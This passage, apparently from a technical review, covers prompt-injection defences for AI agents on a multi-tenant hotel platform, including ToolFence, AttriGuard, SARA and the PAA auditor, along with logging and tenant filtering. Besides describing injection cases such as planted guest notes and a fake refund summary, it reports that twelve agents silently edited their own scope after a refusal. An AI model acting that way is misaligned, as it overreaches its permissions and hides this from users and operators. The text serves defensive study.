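| ASB: text in tool results and stored memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
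| MCPTox: text in tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB: attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

No AgentDojo attack succeeded with the three other models tested either. On 200 AgentDojo cases, ToolFence increased the average time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. This delay is much smaller than AttriGuard's because most calls need no extra model.

The argument rules account for much of the protection. When Li and colleagues removed them, attack success on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B rose from 5.1% to 24.0%.

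In a separate test of permissions added during a task, ToolFence wrongly accepted only 5 of 285 unauthorized proposals (1.75%) and accepted all 227 legitimate ones. This result is less impressive than it looks, because ToolFence refused 226 of the unauthorized proposals for coming at the wrong stage or exceeding the limit on uses, which are kinds of violation the researchers had added to the test. Of the other 59, it refused 31 for using the wrong tool and 23 for taking a value from the wrong source. The five it accepted all came from one banking task in which the user's own request contained the attacker's account number, so ToolFence had no basis for rejecting the number.

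On a shared platform, the most serious mistake could happen during set-up, when a model decides which arguments are sensitive. The agent may choose any value for the others, so if the model classed the hotel argument as an ordinary search option, ToolFence would not restrict it. An operator should check by hand how the model classified every argument that selects a tenant.

### When a proper call depends on retrieved text

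The Rossi booking is also a problem for methods that look for what caused a call. The agent can learn which hotel to query only from a tool result, so the result has to influence the call. The manager still authorized the call, because she asked for that hotel's arrivals.

In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 matched cases to test how much this matters. In each case, an agent adds someone to a calendar event or to Slack, sends money, or sends an email. In one, a user asks for a transfer to Alice, and her account number appears in the user's request in one version and in the result of a legitimate lookup in the other. The transfer and the user's permission are the same in both versions.

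They scored the calls with a method modelled on CausalArmor, another guard. The method removes the user's request and each piece of outside text in turn, and measures how much each supports the proposed call. A lower score means the call relies more on outside text and so looks more like an attack. Moving the value from the request to the lookup lowered the score in all 24 cases, by an average of 1.18 with Llama 3.3 70B as the scoring model and 1.01 with Gemma 3 12B.

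Unauthorized calls, such as a transfer to someone other than Alice, did score lower than authorized calls that used a lookup, but only by 0.53 and 0.46 on average. The harmless change in where a value came from moved the score about twice as far as the loss of authorization did. With a threshold that flagged none of the authorized calls, the score caught only 12 of 48 unauthorized calls with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma.

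This is a strong objection to using such a score as the final decision, but AttriGuard doesn't do that. Earlier work by He and colleagues distinguished text that supplies a fact from text that steers the agent, and AttriGuard's rewriting is meant to keep the facts. In the Rossi case, the second run should still find the hotel in the booking and propose the same call. Ahad and colleagues report that AttriGuard allowed every harmless run they tested, which supports this answer to the objection.

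AttriGuard did less well when the context also contained an instruction that conflicted with the user's request. The researchers checked authorized and unauthorized calls 240 times each:

| | Authorized calls | Unauthorized calls |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed automatically because the second run proposed the same call | 70 of 240 | 138 of 240 |
| Sent to the judge | 169 of 240 | 101 of 240 |
| Blocked by the judge | 112 of 169 (66%) | 86 of 101 (85%) |
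| Blocked in total | 113 of 240 (47%) | 87 of 240 (36%) |

The judge was stricter with unauthorized calls, but fewer of them reached it. The 240 checks came from only 24 cases, and the confidence interval for the difference in total blocks runs from 36 percentage points fewer for unauthorized calls to 15 points more. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AttriGuard blocks authorized calls more often than unauthorized ones, but it does show that a strict judge is of limited use if many unauthorized calls never reach it. The researchers supplied the unauthorized calls, so these figures don't measure how often an agent would make them.

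AttriGuard looked better when Ahad and colleagues let agents finish 14 tasks with text present that conflicted with the user's request. The unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. The user's intended outcome occurred in 38 runs without it and 47 with it, though that increase could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that AttriGuard would prevent more legitimate work when the text conflicted with the request than when it agreed, but they report the opposite.

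Agents still did what the user wanted in 12 of 13 cases after AttriGuard blocked a bad call, but in none of the nine cases where it blocked a proper one. The researchers also found a fault in the version they tested, which let 18 of 168 calls with real consequences run without the usual check after AttriGuard had blocked an earlier call. They reported the fault, and a local patch restored the check.

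A semantic judge doesn't avoid the problem. The AgentWatcher monitor uses a model to apply written rules to the text that most influenced a call. When outside text agreed with the user's request, it flagged 4 of 24 authorized calls and 21 of 24 unauthorized ones. When the text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 48 calls, including the authorized ones. On the booking platform, a monitor that behaved like this would let one guest's note block the manager's legitimate work.

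Ahad et al. are right that knowing what influenced a call isn't enough to determine whether the user authorized it. Their evidence against AttriGuard as a complete system is weaker, because it performed fairly well in live tasks. He et al. accept part of the objection. They exclude tasks in which the user lets outside text fully determine the action that the attacker wants, and they suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it.

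### Separating what prompted a call from what permits it

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* proposes a system called SARA, which keeps one record of what outside text has urged the agent to do and another of what the agent has properly established. Neither record can extend what the user authorized. SARA works as follows:

1. It turns the user's request into a contract listing the permitted effects, operations and scope, along with any values the user supplied.
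2. A separate model reads each tool result without the user's request and reports whether the text urges an action that the available tools could perform. If so, SARA records the tool and values involved, but doesn't treat the text as malicious.
3. From then on, SARA reviews every call that would change something. It reviews a read only if the read uses a tool that the outside text urged the agent to use and the request doesn't determine its arguments.
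4. In a review, SARA allows the call only if it has all three kinds of support: Auth(*c*) = *G*(*c*) ∧ *C*(*c*) ∧ *A*(*c*).

*G* requires the call to stay within the user's goal. *C* requires that earlier steps established whatever the call depends on, and that those steps succeeded and served the task. *A* requires acceptable support for every argument.

For the Rossi party, the agent finds hotel B in the booking the manager asked about, so a proper step supports the identifier. With the shuttle-bus note, the separate model should record an instruction to call `get_reservations` for hotel B. The manager's request for hotel A's arrivals does not support that value, so SARA would refuse the call. SARA could miss a note that mentioned hotel B only as a fact, because then there might be no instruction to record and no review.

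SARA also has a rule for values that turn up again later. Suppose the agent reads the note and then lists all the hotels the manager can access. Hotel B now appears in a legitimate tool result, but SARA still counts it as unsupported unless the user's request or the contract supports it independently. The rule stops an attacker's value from gaining trust through repetition, but it could also cause false refusals. If a guest's note happened to urge a call for the Rossi party's hotel, SARA might reject a lookup the manager needed.

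In the reported tests on AgentDojo, SARA cut the attack success rate from 15.79% to 0.06% for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, and from 33.28% to 0.62% for one running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On AgentDyn, where agents often have to follow legitimate instructions from outside content, the rates fell from 16.07% to 0.17% and from 30.91% to 0.63%, respectively. During attacks, the agents completed at least as many of their users' tasks with SARA as without it. The tests used fixed attack templates, so attackers who adapt might do better.

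ToolFence and SARA both let a tool call use a value from retrieved text without treating that text as permission. ToolFence decides in advance which tool a value may come from, and ordinary software makes the final comparison, so an operator can easily see why ToolFence refused a call. SARA works out the support for a call as the task proceeds. This should suit tasks whose steps are hard to predict, but it leaves more decisions to a model.

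The field a value comes from matters too. If ToolFence accepted any hotel identifier in the output of `get_reservations`, it would also accept one a guest had typed into a note. The rule for the Rossi task should therefore accept only the booking's hotel field, which the platform fills in.

### Reads across tenants

All the verdicts on hotel B here are inferences from how the methods work. Researchers tested MELON, AttriGuard, ToolFence and SARA on AgentDojo, which simulates one user's office, Slack, travel and bank accounts and has no argument that selects another customer's records. Li and colleagues list recipients, destinations, web addresses, file paths, accounts, amounts and permissions as the sensitive arguments for their within-tool attacks, and they don't describe testing their per-call judge with a tenant argument. ClawGuard has rules for commands, file paths and network addresses,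 and would need equivalent rules for hotels.

A bank account number is a fairly close substitute for a hotel identifier, since both are short values that a tool accepts without checking. But a payment with a changed account number moves money, while a `get_reservations` call with a changed hotel only reads data, and some of these systems treat reads leniently. ToolFence instructs the model that reviews new permissions to grant reads unless they plainly serve a different goal. SARA's evaluation doesn't count a read as a successful attack unless it leads to an unauthorized outside effect.

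This makes sense for an assistant that works with one person's files, because reading a file harms nobody until its contents are sent somewhere. On the booking platform, reading hotel B's reservations may already be an incident. The agent can also put B's data into its answer to the manager, which requires no further tool call for these checks to examine. An operator who adopts one of these systems should treat the hotel argument as sensitive in every tool, including read-only ones, and test the system on planted notes and on managers' genuine requests to compare two hotels.

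## What a check at the tool call cannot see

A manager's request to compare hotels A and B can be identical to an impostor's, and so can the call that follows. Suppose *x* is everything a detector receives, including the request, the history and the call. If *x* is identical in both cases, then

P(flag | *x*, authorised) = P(flag | *x*, unauthorised)

For such requests, the detection rate equals the false-positive rate, however good the detector is. If the models in the hotel experiment had been used as detectors, GPT-5.6 would have stopped both impostors and honest managers, and Claude without the written prohibition would have stopped neither.

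Baig and colleagues rightly call this "an authority question, not a detection problem". Even an honest manager may ask for a comparison that she has no right to make, so good intentions don't establish authority.

A detector can receive more than text. A login from a new device suggests an impostor, and the platform can ask for a second proof of identity before it combines two hotels' data. These checks help establish who is at the keyboard, but not whether the manager may compare the two hotels' figures. That depends on her employer and, if the hotels have different owners, on their contracts. The platform has to record that permission, and ordinary software can then look it up.

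### Attacks spread over several steps

Suppose a guest's note claims that hotels A and B now share a front desk, and the agent records this in its own words in the shift notes, a file that the staff trust. The next morning it reads the shift notes and prepares a joint arrivals list. Saving a note and following the shift notes are both ordinary work.

*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "staged prompt injection" for an attack in which the attacker tailors the text to the task, at least two connected steps advance the attack, and the agent still delivers what the user asked for. In one case, an agent reconciling refunds should have issued two and left a third order alone because the customer already had the money. The attacker planted a summary stating that the earlier refund had never arrived. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine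 records, which matched, then paid out another $3,612.59 and listed the payment in its report as a correction.

The researchers built their attacks as follows:

1. They recorded 320 harmless runs each of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, in eight kinds of work, such as order handling, email and code review.
2. A model studied a complete run and designed planted text for it, with a fixed harmful goal.
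3. The agent did the task again from the same starting point. The planted text was the only deliberate change, and it stayed the same throughout the run.
4. If the attack failed, a model diagnosed the failure and the process started afresh, within a limit of one to three attempts.
5. The researchers reviewed the successes and kept 479, each paired with its harmless run.

Of these attacks, 417 took three or more steps, and in 387 the agent completed all of the user's work. The set contains only successful attacks, so it shows that such attacks are possible but not how often they work.

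The researchers then found all 3,112 points at which an agent was about to send a message, make a lasting change or hand over a result. At 1,140 of them, the pending action would have advanced an attack. At each point, an auditor receives the original task, the history so far and the pending action, and must pass or block that action.

Their own auditor, Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA), uses a language model for the judgments and ordinary code for the final rule:

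1. Code lists every text the agent has received and marks those an attacker could have written. The model extracts what the user asked for.
2. The model breaks the pending action into parts, such as the recipient, the amount and any claim it makes. For each part, it identifies the text that supplied the value and the text that drove the decision.
3. The model judges whether the user's task justifies each use, whether the use changes the action materially, and whether other evidence contradicts it. Code confirms that the passages the model quotes really exist.
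4. Code blocks the action if a text open to attackers had an unjustified, material effect on some part of it. The text must also have either steered the decision without the standing to do so or conflicted with other evidence.

In the refund case, the agent could properly have taken an amount from the planted summary. Its mistake was treating the summary's claim that a payment had failed as a reason to pay again.

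The table compares PAA with two earlier auditors. VIGIL compares an action with the user's stated intent, and ARGUS also checks whether trusted text supports the action. "Caught" is the share of attack-advancing actions the auditor blocked, and "false blocks" is the share of other actions it blocked.

| Auditor and its model | Claude Code: caught | Claude Code: false blocks | Codex: caught | Codex: false blocks |
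|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAA, Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.1% | 6.0% | 86.0% | 7.7% |
| PAA, GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 21.9% | 67.9% | 14.0% |
| ARGUS, Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.1% | 32.5% | 47.3% | 15.8% |
| ARGUS, GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| VIGIL, Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.4% | 14.1% | 30.7% | 22.6% |
| VIGIL, GPT-5.5 | 19.6% | 14.4% | 15.1% | 11.8% |

The comparison somewhat favors PAA, because ARGUS and VIGIL don't judge an agent's final message and the scoring counts each of those messages as a pass. On tool calls alone, with Claude Sonnet 5 on Claude Code, ARGUS caught 75% of the calls that advanced an attack and blocked 48% of the other calls, while PAA caught 87% and blocked 7%. On Codex, ARGUS caught 78% and blocked 20%, while PAA caught 88% and blocked 7%.

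Some of PAA's false blocks are debatable. In one group of Codex tasks, the user had forbidden new files but the agent's installed instructions required one, and PAA often blocked its creation. Without those tasks, PAA's false-block rate on Codex with Claude Sonnet 5 falls from 7.7% to 5.6%.

The disruption to harmless work is clearer when measured over whole runs. With Claude Sonnet 5, PAA interrupted 5% to 7% of the harmless runs in which the agent changed or sent something, and it withheld the finished result in 8% to 14% of all harmless runs. A hotel that lost its arrivals list on roughly one morning in ten would probably switch the auditor off. With GPT-5.5, PAA withheld the result in 21% to 38% of harmless runs.

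When Liu and colleagues replayed the attacked runs, the first action PAA blocked was one that advanced the attack in about 88% of them with Claude Sonnet 5. But PAA never stopped a live agent, and no attacker wrote text designed to defeat it. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that steering text disguised as data gets past PAA when nothing visible contradicts it. The claim about the shared front desk could get past PAA this way, since a booking system may have no record of which hotels share staff.

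PAA also doesn't audit reads. A call for hotel B's reservations would go ahead, and the auditor wouldn't act until the agent wrote B's data into a file or an answer. The auditor does examine the final answer, which a check on tool calls never receives.

A simpler check may do better on the hotel case. The attack ends in a call for hotel B during a task about hotel A, however many steps lead up to it. Software that compares the hotel in the call with the hotel on record for the task will refuse the call regardless of why the agent made it, provided that no earlier step could change that record.

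### What a refusal gives away

A refused call can still leak information to an attacker. Suppose an agent under an attacker's influence looks up a named guest at hotel D. If the server returns "not permitted" when the reservation exists and "not found" when it doesn't, the agent learns whether that person is staying there, even though it receives none of D's records. It can then pass this on in a message.

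*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that attempts a protected action, learns something from the refusal, and reveals it through a later call that looks harmless. Software that tracks where data goes will miss the leak because the refused call returned no data to track. One refusal reveals little, but repeated attempts can reveal more. If each attempt has two possible outcomes, *n* attempts can distinguish up to 2ⁿ possibilities, so ten can identify one of 1,024.

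Chinaei's defence, the Agentic Reference Monitor, stands between the agent and its tools and keeps a graph of calls, results and refusals. When it refuses a call, it links the refusal to the agent's next call, because the refusal may have influenced that call. It then refuses any call it can trace back to a refusal through such a link.

Chinaei accepts that this rule is crude. It can block harmless calls that follow a refusal, and it can miss a leak that the agent delays. If an agent on the booking platform mistyped a hotel's identifier, the rule would refuse its corrected call as well. If software applied the published rule literally, that new refusal would taint the next call too, and every later call would be refused. An operator would have to limit the rule to calls that send data out, or let a person clear the refusal.

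The evidence is also thin. Chinaei tested the system on three hand-built scenarios, each designed to need a feature that the simpler comparison system lacked. Only one scenario involved a refusal. The new system blocked all three and the simpler one missed all three, which shows that the features work as intended. Chinaei did not measure a false-positive rate.

An easier remedy for hotel D is to give the same answer, in about the same time, whether a reservation is forbidden or doesn't exist. Staff who are missing a permission may then waste time looking for a booking that appears not to exist, but that seems acceptable to protect guest records.

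A refusal can also prompt the agent to look for a way around it. In the hotel experiment, twelve agents that couldn't name another hotel through the tool changed their own scope instead, and none told the user. An operator who counted refusals as successes would have missed these scope changes.

### How logs mislead

Operators depend on logs to find what their checks missed. The hotel experiment gives unusually good evidence of how logs fail, because the researchers could compare their monitor's findings with what the agents actually did.

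Their first monitor found only five of those twelve agents. Each agent's scope was set in a file, and the monitor checked only whether the agent was using a file at the original location. It caught the five agents that had written a new file elsewhere but missed the seven that had edited the original. The researchers found all twelve when they worked out which hotel each call was scoped to. A log should therefore record the scope that the server applied, not only the credential or file that the caller presented.

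Some agents used a session file that belonged to a neighbouring trial. The server recorded their calls under the trial named in the file, so one Claude agent appeared to have obeyed an injection when another agent had made the call. The researchers noticed the error only because the times didn't match. A stolen token causes the same confusion on a live service, where the log records the thief's actions under the name of the token's owner.

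An attempt to get another hotel's data can also leave no trace in the log. After the researchers removed the hotel argument, agents using a command line could still try to name another hotel, and the monitor could count those attempts. Over MCP, a well-formed call had no field for a hotel, and the monitor recorded no attempts. We can't tell from that result whether the agents would have requested the data if the field had existed. It would partly help if the server logged malformed calls and the application running the agent saved the model's output before any software rejected it.

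Logs may leave out some of the data a query reached. On the system that Baig and colleagues studied, a returning guest's booking at one hotel can point to a contact record that another hotel created. In the worst such relationship, 15.72% of rows linked records from different tenants. A query could filter the reservations correctly and still fetch another hotel's guest details. An earlier version of the log listed only the main table, so the entry for such a query looked normal. The developers changed the software to filter and log every joined table.

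The log doesn't record the filter that selects the hotel. If a manager's agent reads hotel B's reservations instead of hotel A's, the entry shows the same account and the same reservations table, so nothing looks wrong.

### What a log record needs

Each of these failures points to a field that was missing. Suppose a guest's note has led the manager's agent to fetch hotel B's arrivals during a task about hotel A. A useful record of that call might look like this:

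| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The manager's account | Whose authority did the call use? |
| Caller | Her front-desk agent, identified by its own key | Did her agent make the call, or did something else use her token? |
| Working tenant | Hotel A, from the page she had open | Which hotel did the task concern? |
| Scope in force | {B} | Which hotel did the server apply? |
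| Tables touched | Reservations and guest registry | What kinds of data did the query reach? |
| Filter applied | Hotel B, on both tables | Could another hotel's rows have come back? |
| Source of each argument | Date: the manager's request. Hotel: a guest's note on a reservation at A | Where did the choice of hotel come from? |

This record shows that the agent went outside the hotel it was working for, and that the identifier for B came from a guest. A log of refusals would not include the call, because it passed the entitlement check.

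A change to one entry would point to a different cause. If the hotel had come from the manager's own request, this would be an ordinary comparison or someone else using her account. An unknown caller would suggest a stolen token. If the filter covered reservations but not the guest registry, the fault would be in the server. The scope and the filter should always agree, but sometimes they don't, so both are worth recording.

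Investigators also need each call's time, outcome and task number, so that they can put calls in order and see what followed a refusal. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, recommends a traceable sequence of actions across sessions. The protocol no longer has its own sessions, so the platform has to supply the task number that links the calls.

The caller entry depends on each agent having its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends this, with separate keys or certificates for every agent. The caller entry would then reveal a thief using the manager's token, unless the thief had also stolen her agent's key.

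The principal, the scope, the tables and the filter are the more trustworthy fields, because the server verified or applied them itself. The source of each argument has to come from the application that runs the agent, and often the working hotel does too. If a customer runs that application, both entries are unverified, and a compromised caller can invent them. The log should show which entries the server verified. Even an application that hasn't been compromised may not be able to identify the source correctly, since "hotel B" could appear in a guest's note and in a list of the manager's hotels. Recording every place where the value appeared is safer than picking one.

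An attacker who gets into the server may try to rewrite the log. Chinaei guards against this by including in each entry a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the entry before it, so that changing one entry breaks the chain after it. Someone who can rewrite the entire log can recompute the chain, so the operator should keep copies of recent hashes elsewhere. A hash chain also can't correct an entry that was false from the start, such as one that names a credential's owner when someone else used it.

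A log of every prompt and result is a risk on a shared service because it puts all the hotels' guest data in one place, and anyone who can search it can read data across tenants. For most calls, the platform can store a reference to the guest's note instead of its text. It should also restrict access to the log by hotel, as it does for reservations.

### Baselines and alerts

The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data, because the protocol leaves the details of logging to developers. The agency wants logs to help detect repeated or malformed requests and authorization failures. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) also lists insufficient logging and monitoring as a threat category.

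Governments now ask for more than a record of prompts and answers. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by six agencies in five countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), recommends readable logs of tool use and results, and rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. TechInformed reports that the guidance also tells operators to monitor memory, internal reasoning and changes of identity or privilege. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggested live monitoring, alerts for unauthorised behaviour and a way to halt an agent. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Monitor* requires Australian government agencies to monitor their agents continuously and suggests checking that each agent stays within its permitted scope.

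The joint guidance acknowledges that agents' logs are large, repetitive and loosely structured. Storing everything may help after an incident, but alerts need a few well-chosen fields.

The most specific advice on baselines comes from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, as summarised in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. They advise operators to start with their highest-risk agents and collect at least 30 days of data before tuning any detection rules. Operators also need models of normal behaviour built for agents, because software designed around human users will treat an agent's rapid calls as suspicious. AWS sells monitoring products, so it has an interest in this advice, but the reasoning is sound. Help Net Security points out that the riskiest agents are already running while this data is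 collected.

A baseline would work well against bulk theft. If the manager's agent normally reads another hotel's data twice a month, 50 such reads in an hour will stand out, but one extra read caused by a guest's note won't. An operator with 200 properties may compare hotels all day, so the platform needs a separate baseline for each account or type of job. A 30-day baseline can also be misleading for a seasonal business, and if an attack or a server fault is already under way during those days, the baseline will treat it as normal.

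Some alerts don't need a baseline. The platform can raise one from the first day if:

- the scope includes a hotel outside the principal's entitlement;
- the scope differs from the filter, or a table that holds several hotels' data has no filter;
- the manager's token arrives from an unknown caller;
- the scope differs from the working hotel, and the identifier came from text that a guest could write.

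The last of these would catch the hotel B call. It would also flag a guest's honest request to move a booking to B, so a person should review each flagged call before anyone treats it as an attack.

The SANS and AWS guidance recommends software that automatically suspends an agent when it crosses a threshold. That is sensible when a token makes thousands of exports. But if a single suspicious read were enough to suspend an agent, any guest could shut down the front desk's agent by leaving a note that triggers one. The platform could instead stop only that task and leave the manager's other work running.

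## Taking the choice of tenant away from the model

The manager's agent can ask for hotel B's arrivals only because `get_reservations` has a hotel argument. A developer can remove that argument and have the server take the hotel from the manager's signed login token, which the agent can't alter. A guest's note may still lead the agent to try to get hotel B's reservations, but the agent has no way to name hotel B in the call. This protection works however the note is worded, because no software has to recognise the note as an attack.

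Some products already do part of this. Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* describes "Authenticated Parameters", which fill a tool's inputs from the user's login token instead of from the model. Oracle's MCP server for databases passes the end user's identity to the database with the query, according to Oracle A-Team's *end to end identity propagation for oracle database tools mcp server*. Baig and colleagues set out a complete design for their hotel system.

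### Five rules for the hotel tool

The design has five rules:

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No tool has an argument that selects a tenant | `get_reservations(hotel_id, date, limit)` | `get_reservations(date, limit)` |
| The entitlement comes only from a verified token | The server may also trust a header that names the user | The server reads the hotels from a token whose cryptographic signature it has checked |
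| Software below the tool applies the hotel filter | Each tool's developer has to remember the filter | A developer can't write a query that lacks it |
| Every joined table gets the same filter | The filter covers reservations only | The filter also covers the guest registry |
| One function reduces personal data in all output | Each tool has its own masking, or none | Every result passes through the same masking |

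When a task concerns one of several hotels, Baig and colleagues suggest a separate tool that lists the manager's hotels and lets the agent pick one. The server then checks the pick against the entitlement. This gives the choice back to the model, so an agent under a guest's influence could pick hotel B, and the check would pass as it did before. The manager should therefore pick the hotel herself, on a page that the agent can't operate.

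The token lists a user's hotels as groups, with names such as `/tenants/17/manager`. An early version of the code accepted digits from other scripts in these names, so two names that looked different to an administrator could give access to the same hotel. The researchers also chose to refuse any token with a malformed grant, because if the software only skipped the grant, a manager would lose access to a hotel and her colleagues would treat this as an ordinary fault. In a test, the deployed server refused all seven requests without valid credentials, including one with an altered token and one with an unsigned token. The researchers didn't test whether it accepts a valid token.

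Applying the tenant filter in a layer below the tools leaves fewer places to forget it. If each tool adds its own filters, a platform with 30 tools and 20 tables of hotel data has up to 600 places where one could be left out.

The rule on joined tables closes the leak through shared guest records, which can happen without an attacker. A join is a query that combines rows from two tables. In Baig and colleagues' system, about two fifths of the links between tables crossed between tenants at least once. In the worst case, 15.72% of a link's rows connected different hotels' records, and every crossing record they inspected there contained a name and a telephone number. Another link from the same table crossed between tenants in only 0.0014% of rows, so a developer can't guess which joins are dangerous.

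In the new design, developers declare a join instead of writing it in SQL, and the software adds a condition that both rows must belong to the same hotel. As a result, staff may see some bookings without the guest's details, unless the platform keeps a separate copy of those details for each hotel.

The masking function hides phone numbers and email addresses and reduces a date of birth to the year. It leaves names visible because the front desk needs to know who is arriving. In a test on 500 real records, no raw phone number or email address got through. The function masks values based on the database column's name, so it would probably miss a phone number that a guest typed into a note.

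### Confinement to the entitlement

Baig and colleagues argue that these rules confine an agent to its principal's entitlement, even if an attacker controls every call it makes:

1. No call names a tenant, so the scope doesn't depend on anything the agent writes.
2. The scope comes only from the verified token, so it equals the entitlement E(p).
3. Every query carries a filter for E(p) on all its tables, so every row it returns belongs to a tenant in E(p).

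If σ is any sequence of calls in the manager's session, then

Rows(σ) ⊆ ⋃ Rows(t), taken over all t in E(p)

The manager's agent therefore can't read hotel D. But the right-hand side still contains hotels A, B and C, the same set an injected agent could reach when the tool had a hotel argument that the server checked correctly. The five rules protect against faults such as a forgotten filter, an open join or a forged header, but they don't separate A from B. As in the hotel experiment, removing the argument keeps B's data out only if something else has narrowed the scope to A.

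The argument also rests on four assumptions:

- All data leaves through the software that adds the filter and the function that masks personal data.
- The identity service lists the right hotels for each user.
- Nothing changes the scope while a database connection is in use.
- No connection that carries one user's scope serves another user.

Baig and colleagues say that this is not a machine-checked proof. They tested the design with 228 automated checks, of which 225 passed. In the other three, the system refused bad input as intended but returned an unexpected error code. The researchers also ran the production code with one real account's entitlement, and no query returned a row from outside that entitlement. An earlier version of one test recorded the same verdict whatever the query returned, so it could not fail.

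### Filtering in the database or in the application

The best place for the filter is the database itself. Many databases offer row-level security, which decides for each row whether the current user may see it. In PostgreSQL, a table with row security on but no policy returns no rows, so a developer who forgets the policy gets an empty result instead of a leak. The table's owner usually bypasses the policies, though, so an agent's server shouldn't connect as the owner. Commands that act on a whole table, such as TRUNCATE, which empties it, also ignore the policies.

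MySQL, the database behind the hotel system, has no row-level security. Baig and colleagues built a substitute from views, saved queries that behave like tables. Each view includes the hotel filter, and the server's account can read the views but not the tables beneath them.

For teams that can't alter the database, they propose a single application module that builds every query. It accepts only queries made by its own builder, which always adds the filter, and it raises an error if a developer passes it raw SQL. The database account the module uses can still read everything.

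| | Views in the database | One application module |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the database | A view for each table, and restricted accounts | None |
| What happens if a developer forgets the filter | The view applies it anyway | The program stops with an error |
| What code gets if it bypasses the filter | A refusal (ERROR 1142) and no rows | Every tenant's rows |

The difference matters most when something unexpected happens, such as a developer writing a quick reporting script that opens its own database connection. With the views, the script fails, but with the module it can read hotels A to D and every other hotel on the platform, because its query doesn't go through the module.

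The production system uses the module instead of the views because the views need a change to the main database that the operator hasn't yet approved. The researchers saw the database refuse a bypass, but only on a local copy. An analysis of the server's code found that every tool goes through the builder, but someone has to repeat the analysis whenever the code changes.

The third assumption, a fixed scope, also depends on the database. Microsoft's *sp_set_session_context (Transact-SQL)* documents a flag that makes a value read-only once the server has set it. MySQL has no equivalent for the variable that holds the scope, so code that reaches the connection can change the scope. Where the flag exists, developers still have to turn it on. In an example from Microsoft, the tool Data API builder sends the user's role to the database with the flag off.

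Row-level security suits narrow tools better than a tool that lets the agent write its own SQL. Microsoft says its version is for systems in which an application controls the queries, and that people who can write any query may be able to infer that hidden rows exist. An agent with a general SQL tool can also write any query.

### The cost of filtering by several hotels

An index on the hotel column lets a database go straight to one hotel's rows. This works for a simple condition such as "hotel = A", but the manager's scope is a list of hotels. The obvious ways to test whether a hotel is on the list put the column inside a function, which makes the database read the whole index. Baig and colleagues avoided this by turning the list into a small temporary table and joining it to the data.

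For a scope of three hotels, the median query on a large table took 5,781 milliseconds with the function and 101 milliseconds with the join, and both returned the same rows. The join helps only if the table has an index on the hotel column, and about a fifth of the tables that agents could query had no such index.

The number of hotels matters as well. This table gives median times in milliseconds:

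| Hotels in scope | Application module | Views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,378 | 186 |
| 3 | 444 | 383 |
| 10 | 1,065 | 892 |
| 15 | 10,005 | not measured |
| 20 | 10,117 | 1,549 |

The module's queries became more than nine times slower when the number of hotels rose from 10 to 15. The database had switched from the index on hotels to one on deleted records, because the module also excludes reservations that staff have deleted. The researchers think an index covering both columns would fix this, but they couldn't add one because they could test only a read-only copy of the database. On this system at least, the safer option is also faster, though the exact threshold would differ on other databases.

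To satisfy the fourth assumption, the server opens a new connection for every request, so that none carries over another user's scope. Opening one took 638 milliseconds, partly because the researchers' own network route was slow. Reusing connections and resetting the scope each time would be faster, but a faulty reset would cause the leak that the rule is meant to prevent.

Strict filters can also hide too much. In one busy table, more than three quarters of the rows had no hotel recorded, so neither version would return them. That is safe, but an agent asked for a total could get it wrong without any sign of a problem.

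### Searching documents by permission

Agents also search documents, such as staff handbooks and maintenance reports. A common method splits each document into chunks and converts every chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The search converts the question in the same way and returns the chunks with the closest vectors. If all the hotels share one collection, a question about a broken boiler at hotel A may bring back hotel D's repair report because it is the closest match. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this as a search that runs without information about who is asking.

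Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, state what a safe search has to return. For a user *u*, a question *q* and a collection *D*, it is

{*d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit}

Here θ is the minimum relevance, and *P* is the rule that decides whether the user may read document *d*. Ordinary search applies only the relevance condition.

The test used three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents on partly overlapping subjects. Searches ran with or without the permission check, called gating in the paper, and the agent's loop ran either in the client or on the server. Each of the four combinations received 300 questions aimed at another tenant's documents and 90 injection attempts.

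Without gating, 98% to 100% of the cross-tenant questions returned at least one chunk the user was not authorized to see. Injection attempts retrieved another tenant's data in 72 of 90 cases when the client ran the loop and in 56 of 90 when the server did. Gating reduced all of these rates to zero.

The test questions asked for other tenants' documents, so a search that ignored permissions was almost certain to return them, and a filter that removed those documents was just as certain to prevent this if the code worked. The results therefore confirm that the code worked on this data, but they don't measure how often an ordinary question would leak another tenant's documents on a real service. The documents and the login system were artificial, and both researchers work at Red Hat and evaluated their own implementation in OGX, an open-source framework.

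Gating in the client also scored zero, but only because the client was honest, so the server has to do the filtering.

The measurements of cost are more useful. Gating added about 19 milliseconds to a search, mostly to check the user's login, while the model took several seconds to answer. But the order of the steps matters a great deal. If the software searches first and then removes forbidden chunks, the other tenants' chunks may already have filled the list of results. Arceo and Narsing measured recall, which here is the share of the relevant chunks that the search found among its top five results:

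| Chunks in the shared collection | Recall when filtering follows the search |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

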